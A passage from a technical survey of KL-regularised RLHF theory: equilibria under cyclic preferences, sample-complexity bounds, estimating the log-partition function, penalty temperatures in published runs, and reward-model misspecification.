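In practice the developer estimates the win probabilities and computes the equilibrium π̂ of the estimate P̂. A natural measure of its quality is how far the worst opponent can push its value below ½:

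gap(π̂) = ½ − min J(π̂, π′),

with the true preferences in J and the minimum over all π′. A direct comparison with π* is awkward because π* and π̂ have different worst opponents. Wu and colleagues solve this by using best responses twice. Let o be the worst opponent of π̂, and let b be the best response to o, both under the true preferences. Then

½ = J(π*, π*) ≤ J(π*, o) ≤ J(b, o),

so the gap is at most J(b, o) − J(π̂, o). Both terms now have the same opponent, and the problem has become a single-player one with true score P(y, o). Since π̂ is the softmax policy of P̂(y, π̂), the mean-value lemma gives

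gap(π̂) ≤ η E[(P̂(y, π̂) − P(y, o))²],

where y comes from a policy between b and π̂.

The error in the square has two sources. The model may misjudge how often y beats π̂, and the opponent is o rather than π̂. The opponent's error has no counterpart in reward learning. It is small when the model is good, because o and π̂ are softmax policies for the true and the estimated scores against the same opponent. But Wu and colleagues' bound on it is expensive. For fixed data, their theorem requires

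8η(e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)) C log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C is the coverage coefficient from their Bradley-Terry bound. With 1,000 candidate preference models, C = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 95 million at η = 1 and 2.3 trillion at η = 2. Nearly all of it comes from the opponent's error.

A shorter argument avoids that term. Because J(π̂, π̂) is exactly ½, the gap is the amount by which the worst opponent does better than a copy of π̂. Zhang and colleagues show that such a shortfall is a KL divergence, just as in the single-player case, so

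gap(π̂) = J(π̂, π̂) − J(π̂, o) = (1/η) KL(π̂‖o).

The softmax scores of π̂ and o are P̂(y, π̂) and P(y, π̂), respectively, both against the opponent π̂. The mean-value lemma bounds the gap by η times the mean squared difference between these scores. With Wu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error, the number of comparisons required is 4ηe^(2η) C log(N/δ)/ε, or about 29,000 at η = 1. In the toy case at η = 2, the equilibrium computed from the learned rewards has a gap of about 0.0008.

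Wu and colleagues' results were the first for general preferences with data requirements of order 1/ε and regret of order log T. Earlier results had 1/ε² and √T. In each round of their online method, one response comes from the latest estimated equilibrium and the other from the reference, with no exploration bonus. Their regret bound is

4ηe^(3η)(1 + 4η²e^(6η)) d log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension of the candidate preference models. The second term in the bracket, about 1,600 at η = 1, is again the price of the opponent's error, and the shorter argument removes it. An exponential factor still remains.

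### Replacing the exponential factor with coverage

Zhang and colleagues remove the exponential factor by showing that the equilibrium is stable. The argument resembles the proof of uniqueness. Let v = π̂ − π*, and let E be the largest error, over all responses, in the estimated probability of beating π*. Comparing the two fixed-point equations gives

KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂) = η Σ_y v(y) (P̂(y, π*) − P(y, π*)).

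A term containing v twice has dropped out for the same reason as before. The left side is at least (Σ|v(y)|)² by Pinsker's inequality, and the right side is at most ηE Σ|v(y)|, so the absolute changes in probability add up to at most ηE. This bound depends only on errors against the true equilibrium opponent, although the learner never trains against that opponent.

From this, Zhang and colleagues derive a gap of order

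(η + η³) C_uni log(N/δ)/n

after n comparisons, using the plain least-squares estimate with no pessimism. At η = 10, η + η³ is 1,010, while e^(2η) is about 485 million. The coefficient C_uni measures unilateral coverage, which means that the data must cover every response one player might switch to while the other plays π*.

Some condition like this is necessary in the worst case. If the data contain only pairs of responses that π* often gives, we can't tell from them whether some other response would beat π* every time. But the condition is hard to meet for a language model. If each pair has its own parameter and the data come from the reference policy, C_uni is at least one over the probability of the rarest response. The bound is useful only when the preference model generalises well to rare responses.

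*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/n rate to games of several steps. The method works backwards from the last step, fitting Q-values by least squares and solving a penalised game in each state. A version that replaces the exact solution with T rounds of self-play adds an error of order 1/√T.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also avoids exp(η), by restricting the preference model. Each response y has a vector of d features φ(y), and the probability that y beats y′ is a logistic or similar function of φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y′), where Θᵀ = −Θ. Even a two-by-two Θ can represent both Bradley-Terry preferences and cycles. If a response's features are its reward and the number 1, the product is a difference in reward, as in Bradley-Terry. If three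 responses have feature vectors evenly spaced on a circle, the product gives a cycle.

For these models, Lee and colleagues bound the gap by the squared error in Θ for any strongly convex penalty, so the fast rate doesn't depend on the special form of the KL divergence. Their greedy method has regret of at most order

ηd⁴(log T)²/C_min or d²√(T/C_min),

whichever is smaller. Here the opponent's responses come from an exploration policy, and C_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under that policy. Since C_min is at most 1/d, the first bound grows at least like d⁵. That is 3,125 for five features but 10¹⁵ for a thousand, so the exponential in η has given way to a steep dependence on the number of features.

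### Exploration

These guarantees assume good coverage or pay for its absence. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that INPO's own sampling may not provide it. They construct a problem in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap stays above a constant for all T rounds as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(η/4),

where n is the number of samples per round. At η = 100 and δ = 0.05, this allows about 900 million samples without real progress.

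The proposed remedy, ENPO, trains a second policy to find responses on which the current policy and some alternative differ most, relative to how well the existing data resolve that difference. ENPO samples from this explorer and from earlier policies. The loss also includes a term that favours keeping the policy's own recent responses likely, which prevents exploration from destabilising the update. The regret is of order √T with no exponential factor, but the number of comparisons in round t grows like t³, for a total of about 26 million over 100 rounds. A variant, BENPO, lowers the regret to order log T but requires solving the game exactly in every round.

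Nan and colleagues list Lee and colleagues' result among those that keep an exponential factor. Lee and colleagues' theorem has no such factor, but it assumes an exploration policy with a good C_min. Such a policy has to find varied enough responses, which is the difficulty ENPO addresses.

A lighter version, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with it for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and compared it with INPO and with XPO, an exploratory method based on the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

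| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO, eight times the step | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, default step | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, eight times the step | 47.9% | 55.1% |

INPO and DENPO performed about equally well at the default step size. At the largest step size, which was paired with a KL penalty a quarter as strong, INPO's performance collapsed, while DENPO achieved its best results. DENPO's advantage is therefore mainly that it tolerates aggressive updates.

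The experiment provides little evidence about cyclic preferences, because the training feedback came from a reward model that gives each response a single score. The settings are also far outside the range where the local analysis of the cycle predicts convergence. INPO's default corresponds to η = 400 and α of about 133, but the largest stable step at that temperature is 0.06 in the certain-win cycle.

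### What equilibrium offers when preferences cycle

Since J(π*, π′) is at least ½ for every opponent π′,

P(π′, π*) ≤ ½ + (1/η) [KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π*‖π_ref)].

No policy at least as close to the reference as π* can beat π* more than half the time. A policy further from the reference can, but its win rate against π* exceeds one half by at most the extra divergence divided by η.

This protection is valuable when the reference is uneven. Suppose the reference gives the responses in the certain-win cycle with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and η = 10. If a developer uses each response's probability of beating the reference as a fixed reward, response 2 scores highest because it beats the common response 1. The softmax policy then gives response 2 78% of the time, and response 3 beats that policy 80% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives the three responses with probabilities 0.326, 0.386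 and 0.288, and no single response beats it more than 53% of the time.

But an equilibrium doesn't resolve a disagreement between people. Koriyama and Liang consider three annotators whose individual rankings are consistent but whose majority preferences form a cycle. If the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium is uniform too, so training changes nothing. An annotator who keeps drawing from it needs three draws on average to get their favourite response. If each new response is the one that most people prefer to the current one, the average falls to two. Koriyama and Liang also question whether fine-tuning should assume a worst-case opponent, since users may never meet the adversary that the resulting policy guards against.

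Keeping a reward model is easiest to justify when preference cycles are weak. Koriyama and Liang prove that the equilibrium then differs from the softmax policy of the average-win reward by a small correction, proportional to the cyclic part of the preferences. The first round of repeated best responses gives the reward-based policy, and the second includes the correction to leading order. In a simulation with 20 responses and moderate random departures from a reward, this approximation closely matched the exact equilibrium. A reward model also requires learning far fewer quantities, and maximising a fixed reward cannot make the policy cycle.

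A developer can look for cycles by taking three responses and computing

|P(1 beats 2) + P(2 beats 3) + P(3 beats 1) − 3/2|.

This is 1.5 for the certain-win cycle, 0.5 for the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, and 0.005 in the toy case. A large value can also occur without a cycle. For example, Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, 5 and 10 give 0.49 because win probabilities level off near 0 and 1. To avoid this, one can replace each probability p with its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and drop the 3/2. The sum is then zero for every Bradley-Terry model.

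## Fitting the update to a neural network

The softmax formula assigns a probability to every possible response, and a network has to produce those probabilities one token at a time. Calculating these target probabilities requires the normalising constant Z, which is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^2,349 responses of 500 tokens, far too many to sum over directly. The network can compute its own probabilities without such a sum, because its next-token probabilities add up to one at each step.

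The methods below also apply to a mirror-descent step, with the latest policy π_t in place of π_ref and the step size α in place of η.

### A regression with one unknown constant

By the inversion formula, log(π_f/π_ref) equals ηf − log Z. A trainer can therefore choose a number b as a stand-in for (1/η) log Z, draw responses from the reference policy and minimise

L_b(π) = E_ref[(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − η(f(y) − b))²].

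If b is right, the loss is zero at π_f and nowhere else. If b is wrong, the target probabilities don't sum to one and no policy can match them. To see what happens then, let f̄ be the average score under the reference policy and split the mean square into a variance and a squared mean:

L_b(π) = Var_ref(log(π/π_ref) − ηf) + (KL(π_ref‖π) − η(b − f̄))².

The variance is zero only at π_f. The other term is smallest when the forward KL between the reference and the policy equals η(b − f̄). Setting b too low therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference, and setting it too high pushes the policy further away.

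### Estimating log Z from samples

Z is the average of exp(ηf) under the reference policy, so a sample average can estimate it:

b = (1/η) log[(1/n) Σ_i exp(ηf(y_i))], with y_1, …, y_n drawn from π_ref.

The logarithm makes this estimate slightly too low on average. In the toy case with the true rewards and eight samples, the bias is about −0.01 and the standard error about 0.11. The estimate gets much worse when η is large and good responses are rare, because most of Z then comes from responses that the sample may not contain.

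*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates b once per prompt from eight reference responses, then trains on one fresh response per prompt from the current policy. With fresh responses, the expected gradient of the squared loss is −2η times the gradient of J, whatever b is, because the average of ∇log π under π is zero. An error in b therefore adds noise but does not move the optimum. It also keeps the logged loss above zero at the optimum, where the squared residual, in units of score, equals the squared error in b.

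Their logs fit this account. On competition mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the regression loss fell steadily as they raised the number of reference samples from 1 to 32, while test accuracy levelled off at eight. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training took 11.0 hours, compared with about 20 for two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, and reached similar or better accuracy. (GRPO scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt.)

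*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loss to responses from an outdated copy of the policy. This copy also serves as the reference policy. The trainer can then run for a long time without waiting for new responses. On coding problems, the resulting model matched a GRPO-trained one after about 200,000 sampled responses instead of 650,000, using data that was up to about 400 updates out of date.

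With outdated data, the value of b affects the optimum, and in practice it differs from the value the theory requires because both groups use a much smaller η to estimate b than to fit the policy. Brantley and colleagues use η = 2 to estimate b and η = 1,000 to fit the policy. For a question that the reference policy answers correctly half the time, η = 2 gives b = 0.72, but the correct value at η = 1,000 is 0.999. In the runs of Ritter and colleagues, this mismatch adds a pull towards the sampling policy, which may explain part of the stability they report.

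### Using the mean reward instead

A simpler choice is b = f̄, the average reward of the sampled responses. Moonshot AI used it to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows what this choice optimises.

In the toy case, (1/η) log Z is 0.510 under the true rewards and the mean reward is 0.43. The gap of 0.080 is the reference policy's regularised suboptimality, so substituting the mean reward for (1/η) log Z leaves out exactly the improvement the update is meant to make. By the formula for L_b, the loss then becomes the variance plus the square of KL(π_ref‖π), which penalises any movement away from the reference.

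With g(y) = η(f(y) − f̄), the exact minimiser is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y) − W(c·exp(g(y)))).

Here W is the Lambert function, which solves W(z)e^(W(z)) = z, and the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. W increases with the score, so the correction limits high-scoring responses the most. In the toy case, c is about 0.12.

| Policy | A | B | C | Regularised suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
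| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.0797 |
| Mean-reward target | 0.294 | 0.305 | 0.401 | 0.0014 |
| Softmax policy | 0.269 | 0.294 | 0.437 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues prove that this minimiser also maximises

E_π[f] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) − (c/2η) χ²(π‖π_ref),

where χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference. The χ² penalty grows with the square of the likelihood ratio, so it mainly prevents large increases in probability. It also persists when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose answers are right or wrong, with rewards 1 and 0, and the current policy is right with probability p. For large α, the weight on χ² approaches p(1 − p)/2. Moving all the probability to correct answers then costs about (1 − p)²/2, or nearly half a point of reward when p is small. The KL cost of the same move, (1/α) log(1/p), shrinks to zero.

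With α = 20 and p = 0.01, the exact softmax step raises accuracy from 1% to almost 100%, while the mean-reward step raises it to 38%. From p = 0.1, the mean-reward step reaches 90%. The paper's approximation for large α, in which the error rate is multiplied by exp(−αp), gives 19% and 88% instead of 38% and 90%, so it is rough when αp is small.

### Why the slower update can be safer

A slower step is useful because training samples only a few responses per prompt, so a wrong answer's target depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a correct one. Suppose there are 16 responses, with p = 0.01 and α = 20, and each response's target is computed from the other 15. In 85% of groups no answer is correct, and the target for every response is no change. If one answer is correct, the estimated log Z rises sharply, and the target for each wrong answer is a 30-million-fold cut in probability.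 With the mean-reward target, the cut is only about fourfold.

Xu and colleagues' error bound covers one update. Let the shortfall be one minus the average reward. Then

new shortfall ≤ (1 − q) × old shortfall + O(√R · [M√(log(N/δ)/n) + √ε_opt + √ε_target]).

Here q is the improvement rate of the exact update, n is the number of samples and N is the number of candidate policies. R bounds the likelihood ratio between the new and old policies, and M bounds the size of its logarithm. The three terms in the bracket come from finite sampling, incomplete minimisation of the loss and errors in the estimated targets.

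Which target has the smaller error term depends on the prompt's success rate p. In the example, where p = 0.01, the bound on ε_target for the estimated log Z is about 400 without constants and logarithms, while a refined analysis of the mean-reward method replaces ε_target with a term of about 1.7. At p = 0.5, the estimated log Z has the smaller term, about 0.06 compared with 37 for the mean reward. Xu and colleagues suggest adapting the penalty to each prompt's success rate, but leave this to later work. Both methods also have a sampling term of order α² log(N/δ)/n, which is 25 log(N/δ) here. For a policy class as large as a neural network's, this term is larger than even the difference at p = 0.01, so the bounds don't show which method is better in practice.

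In their experiments, Xu and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and making 16 updates per batch. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses likelihood ratios for whole responses.

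| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| | GSPO | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| | Policy gradient on fresh data | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| | Mean reward, α = 200 | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| | Mean reward, α = 100 | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| | Mean reward, α = 50 | 22.5% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 36.6% | 27.9% |
| | GSPO | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| | Mean reward, α = 100 | 50.0% | 35.1% |
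| | Mean reward, α = 10 | 50.8% | 37.2% |

The improvement over GRPO is large. The differences from GSPO on the larger model and from fresh-data policy gradients on the smaller one are mostly less than one problem on each year's 30-problem examination. The mean-reward method has a clearer advantage over the fresh-data method in speed, taking 0.0126 milliseconds per token instead of 0.0569, because generating responses in large batches is faster.

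Replacing the mean reward with the estimated log Z in the same loss best isolates the effect of the choice of b. Training with the estimated log Z was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much smaller α. It also reduced the probability of individual responses by much larger amounts. With the mean reward, these reductions were small at first and grew as accuracy improved, as expected from the factor exp(−αp).

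### Cancelling Z

The trainer can avoid choosing b altogether by minimising only the variance in the formula for L_b. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, do this. For two responses to the same prompt, the loss is

[(f(y) − f(y′)) − (1/η) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + (1/η) log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))]².

Log Z cancels from the difference, as it does in direct preference optimisation. If both responses come from the same distribution μ, the expected loss is twice the variance under μ of the net score, f − (1/η) log(π/π_ref). Tang and colleagues prove that π_f is the only minimiser, provided μ can produce every response the reference can. Two samples per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the loss, which avoids the bias from taking the logarithm of an average. With only one response per prompt, a second network can learn b together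 with the policy, and b equals (1/η) log Z at the joint minimum.

This loss resembles the mean-reward loss but subtracts the group's average net score instead of its average reward. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study gradient updates on data from another policy that subtract a baseline from the net score. They show that the optimal policy is a stationary point only if the baseline equals (1/η) log Z there, or if the update weights each response by its likelihood ratio under the two policies. These ratios are products over all tokens, so their variance typically grows exponentially with length. Unlike the average reward, the average net score equals (1/η) log Z at the optimal policy.

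Cao and colleagues also show that a slightly low baseline can be useful. Lowering the baseline by a constant adds a term that trains the policy to imitate the sampled responses. They prove that this works as pessimism, so coverage of a single policy is again enough. Their bounds with and without the shift both shrink like 1/√n. The mean reward is also a low baseline, but it falls further below the correct baseline as the policy moves, so their theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

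### Reweighting reference responses

Instead of regressing on log-probabilities, the trainer can imitate reference responses with exponential weights, minimising

−E_ref[exp(ηf(y)) log π(y)].

This objective equals Z times KL(π_f‖π), plus a constant, so its exact minimiser for each prompt is π_f. Z now only determines how much each prompt is weighted. The method is weaker at large η, because a few responses carry nearly all the weight.

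A resampling version draws several candidates from the reference, keeps one with probability proportional to exp(ηf) and trains on it as if it were a demonstration. This is biased because the best response may not be among the candidates. In the toy case with the true rewards, it keeps C 28% of the time with two candidates and about 39% with eight, and approaches the correct 43.7% as the number of candidates grows.

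Softmax policy mirror ascent changes the update itself so that it needs no normalising constant. Asad, Babanezhad and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent*, apply mirror descent to the logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. With log Σ_y exp(θ(y)) as the mirror map, a step is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)(1 + α(f(y) − f̄)), where f̄ is now the average under π_t.

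The new probabilities sum to one automatically, and none is negative if the scores lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most 1. This update matches the exponential update to first order. From the toy reference, one step of size 1 gives 0.385, 0.321 and 0.294, while the exponential step gives 0.382, 0.310 and 0.308.

A network fits this target by minimising the cross-entropy. This problem is convex if the logits are linear in fixed features, whereas fitting the exponential step with the KL arguments in the opposite order is a non-convex problem even then. Asad and colleagues prove geometric convergence down to a residual error that depends on sampling, the network's limitations and the estimated values. That residual is divided by the smallest starting probability of any state, which makes the bound useless for text. The method matched or beat PPO on video games and simulated robots, but they did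 not test it on language models.

### Following the gradient of J

Policy-gradient training directly maximises J, whose exact maximiser is π_f, without computing Z. Each step samples responses from the current policy, computes each response's net score, subtracts a baseline, and moves the policy's parameters along the average of that difference times ∇log π(y).

Subtracting the log ratio, log(π/π_ref), from the reward gives the correct gradient for the penalty. If the code instead averages the log ratio over the samples and differentiates that average, the resulting gradient is zero in expectation, so there is no penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on slightly outdated data was stable with the log ratio in the reward and unstable with it in the loss.

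The method also depends on fresh samples. When Tang and colleagues computed the reward gradient from the reference policy's responses and added the usual gradient of the KL penalty, training did not converge to the optimum. In the toy case, with one parameter per response and the true rewards, A's probability falls to zero under this combination, while B's ends at 0.53 and C's at 0.47. That policy has a loss of 0.173, more than twice the untrained model's. The gradient from the sampled data pushes A down at a constant rate, while the opposing gradient from the penalty shrinks as the policy gives A less often.

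### Where the final loss comes from

Let π̂ be the exact softmax policy for the learned score, Δ the error in that score and π the network's policy. Then

SubOpt(π) = SubOpt(π̂) + (1/η) KL(π‖π̂) + (E_π[Δ] − E_π̂[Δ]).

The first term is the loss from errors in the score, which the mean-value bound limits. The second is the loss from failing to reach the target policy. The third arises because the network samples a different mixture of the score errors than the target policy does. When a network in the toy case fits the learned rewards with the mean-reward target, the three terms are 0.0160, 0.0001 and 0.0020. The fit is almost perfect, but its small error and the reward model's errors both favour the reference policy, so the loss rises to 0.018.

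The distance from π to π̂ comes mainly from fitting error and sampling error. Fitting error occurs when the target is biased, the optimisation is unfinished or the network cannot represent the target. Sampling error comes from using a few responses in place of all of them. Changing the loss cannot reduce the error in the score, because that requires better labels or more of them.

| Method | Exact minimiser | Error it reduces | Main remaining problem |
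|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated log Z | Softmax policy | Fitting: removes the bias in the target as samples grow | Sampling error when good responses are rare |
| Mean reward | A policy closer to the reference | Sampling: targets vary less | Biased target |
| Variance or pairs | Softmax policy | Fitting: the target has no bias | Responses missing from the data |
| Exponential weights | Softmax policy | Fitting: imitation is a simple loss | Sampling error at large η |
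| Softmax policy mirror ascent | The linear step | Fitting: convex for linear logits | Many small steps |
| Policy gradient | Softmax policy | Fitting, on the policy's own responses | Outdated data |

The network can reach these minimisers only if it can represent them. Most convergence proofs for restricted policy classes assume that the class nearly contains the exact update at every step. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, make the weaker assumption that a policy is close to the best in its class wherever the slope is low. With the KL penalty, their bound on the remaining gap after k updates has one term that shrinks like k^(−2/7) and another, from statistical errors, that grows like k^(4/7). Halving the first term takes about 11 times as many updates, which quadruples the second. The theorem also requires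 the class to contain every mixture of any two of its policies, which is generally not true of neural networks.

The most direct measure of fitting error in training logs is the net score, which at the optimum is the same for every response to a prompt. By the mean-value argument, the loss due to imperfect fitting is approximately η/2 times the variance of the net score over the policy's own responses. For the mean-reward policy in the toy case's table, this estimate is 0.0014, which matches the exact loss to four decimal places. Like the plug-in variance, the estimate can be far too low if the policy almost never gives some excellent response.

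Sampling error shows up as a lower loss on the training responses than on fresh responses to the same prompts, and as extreme changes in the probability of individual responses. Both should shrink with larger groups. Error in the score can't be detected from these logs, because they record the learned reward, which can keep rising while the true reward falls.

Entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, is harder to interpret because the exact softmax policy itself has low entropy when η is large. In Ritter and colleagues' runs on mathematics problems, entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under their method, which also did better than GRPO when allowed several attempts per problem. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares two ways of applying the penalty and finds that neither entropy nor the forward KL explains the difference in their performance.

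## Choosing the temperature and checking that a bound applies

The bounds take η as given and mostly assume scores between 0 and 1. A real training run has a penalty weight β and rewards on some other scale. If the rewards span a range R, dividing the whole objective by R leaves the optimal policy unchanged, puts the scores in the unit range and gives

η = R/β.

With Bradley-Terry rewards, the reward range R is 4.6 if a judge prefers the best response to the worst 99% of the time. The default β = 0.1 in direct preference optimisation (DPO) then corresponds to an η of 46 on the unit scale, not 10. Chen and colleagues point out that preferences are heavily skewed on questions with a single correct answer, which makes R even larger.

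### Settings from published runs

Many runs with checkable answers use GRPO, which standardises the rewards. As *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) writes it out, the method subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt, divides by their standard deviation s, and only then applies the penalty. Dividing by s magnifies every difference in reward, so η becomes R/(βs). For a reward with two values and a success rate p, s is R√(p(1 − p)), and the range cancels:

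η = 1/(β√(p(1 − p))).

This is 2/β when half the answers are correct and about 10/β when 1% or 99% are correct. The penalty is therefore weakest relative to the reward on very hard and very easy prompts. Because p changes during training, the target softmax policy changes too.

Published penalty weights differ by orders of magnitude. *RECIPE* (2026), on planning from instructional videos, uses 0.04, and *PAIR* (2026) uses 0.01 as a "light anchor" for multi-step agents. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), on memory for agents, uses 0.02 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one. Without standardisation, these values would make η about 125. Penalty weights for reasoning models are lower. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model, *Through the Valley* (2025) uses 0.0001, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses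 zero. The last column below shows what each weight would mean for a standardised right-or-wrong reward.

| Work | β | η at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| *RECIPE* | 0.04 | 50 |
| *From Lossy to Verified* | 0.02 | 100 |
| *PAIR* | 0.01 | 200 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| *Through the Valley* | 0.0001 | 20,000 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* | 0 | infinite |

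*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests a penalty with β = 1, which it describes as far above common values. Runs with both this penalty and standardisation needed about as many successful groups of answers as runs with neither, probably because standardisation strengthens the reward term.

The effect of the penalty also depends on which policy it refers to. *DeepSeek-R1* replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. If each stage converges, the inverse temperatures add, so after ten stages the policy has ten times the nominal η relative to the original model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the penalty of 0.04 is relative to the policy that generated the current batch, so 1/β here is a step size α and does not set a lasting limit on drift.

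*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference with keeping the original one and lowering β to β/i in stage i. Both methods have the same optimum if every stage converges, but resets worked better. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model has already proved reliable. This is some evidence for resets even with learned rewards.

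Experiments do not favour one value of β. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), β = 0.001 scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher than β = 0.04 on three measures and 0.6 points lower on a fourth. The run with β = 0.04 produced long, often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps. *AGPO* (2026) reports 77.2% on the MATH benchmark with no penalty (β = 0) and 76.3% with β = 0.001, but without the penalty, performance declined after hundreds of steps. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty made GRPO's error rise during training when rewards were sparse.

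### Which bounds remain informative

The next table shows what the main results require at three temperatures.

| Result | Condition | η = 2 | η = 50 | η = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic loss bound beats the linear one | Errors span less than 8/η | Always | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| Fast rate in the number of labels | Target loss below 1/η | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Logarithmic regret | Labels per response above η² | 4 | 2,500 | 4 million |
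| Likelihood ratio at most exp(η) | None | 7.4 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10⁸⁶⁸ |

At η = 50, the quadratic bound can still help if the reward model is good, but any sample-size bound that contains exp(η) is useless. At η = 2,000, the useful results are those that hold without a penalty, such as the linear error bound and the 1/ε² sample sizes.

The limit exp(η) on the ratio of the softmax policy's probabilities to the reference's is often far too high. With an exact right-or-wrong score, the ratio is at most 1/p for any response, where p is the reference's success rate. If the reference succeeds half the time, the ratio never exceeds 2, even at η = 2,000, so coverage is good at any temperature. The 1/p limit isn't guaranteed for a learned score, because the highest scores may go to responses the reference almost never gives.

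### Two targets

A low regularised suboptimality is a good result only if the penalised objective J is what the developer wants. When average reward is the target, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the difference. For any policy π,

ordinary suboptimality − regularised suboptimality ≤ (1/η)[KL(π_best‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)],

where π_best maximises the average reward. The proof uses only the fact that π_best cannot beat the softmax policy on J. If the best response has reference probability p, the first divergence is log(1/p). In the toy case, the exact softmax policy has no regularised loss, but at η = 2 its average reward is 0.306 below C's, within the bound of 0.72. At η = 10 the shortfall is 0.012 and the bound is 0.015.

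For this reason, Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret. A learner that uses the toy softmax policy at η = 2 for 1,000 rounds has zero regularised regret but an ordinary regret of 306.

Raising η shrinks the bias but removes the statistical advantage. For the bound to guarantee a bias below ε, η must be about log(1/p)/ε, or about 1,400 when p is one in a million and ε = 0.01. Substituting this formula for η into the fast rate, η/ε, gives log(1/p)/ε², which is the slow 1/ε² rate again. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same conclusion for decisions with H steps. With a uniform reference over |A| actions, the bias is at most (H/η) log|A|, and an η large enough to make this small brings back the slow rate.

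With β = 0, J is the average reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that this objective does not depend on the base model and so allows catastrophic forgetting. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty became much better at chat but substantially worse at mathematics. If the developer cares about skills that the reward does not measure, J with β > 0 may be a better target than the average reward, even though its maximiser has a lower average reward.

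### When no candidate reward is right

Suppose the true reward is not among the candidates, and the closest candidate is off by at most ε_app on any response. Nika and colleagues show that, for linear rewards, reward learning then has an extra error of up to 2ε_app, which more data cannot remove.

For regularised suboptimality, the mean-value bound is tighter. Errors of magnitude at most ε_app have a range of at most 2ε_app, so the loss is at most ηε_app²/2. With ε_app = 0.05, this bound is 0.0025 at η = 2 and 0.0625 at η = 50, compared with 0.1 from the linear bound. These figures assume that training finds the closest candidate. In practice, it finds the candidate that best fits the labelled responses, which may be much less accurate on other responses.

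Nika and colleagues also find that DPO can avoid the constant error. Its extra term is at most of order (1/η) KL(π_θ‖π*), where π_θ is the best policy in the class and π* is the softmax optimum, so the term vanishes if the divergence stays bounded and β shrinks like 1/√n. But by the identity for suboptimality, (1/η) KL(π_θ‖π*) is the regularised loss of π_θ. This quantity vanishes only if the policy class approximates the optimum increasingly well as η grows, which is not guaranteed.

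If the error on held-out labels levels off above the label noise as data accumulate, this is a sign that the model class does not contain the true reward. The remedy is a richer model, or a general preference model if the log-odds around triples of responses do not sum to zero. Comparing several reward models of the same kind may not reveal the problem, because they can all make the same mistake.

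### When the policy leaves the data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy where the reward model is reliable. Their argument starts from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

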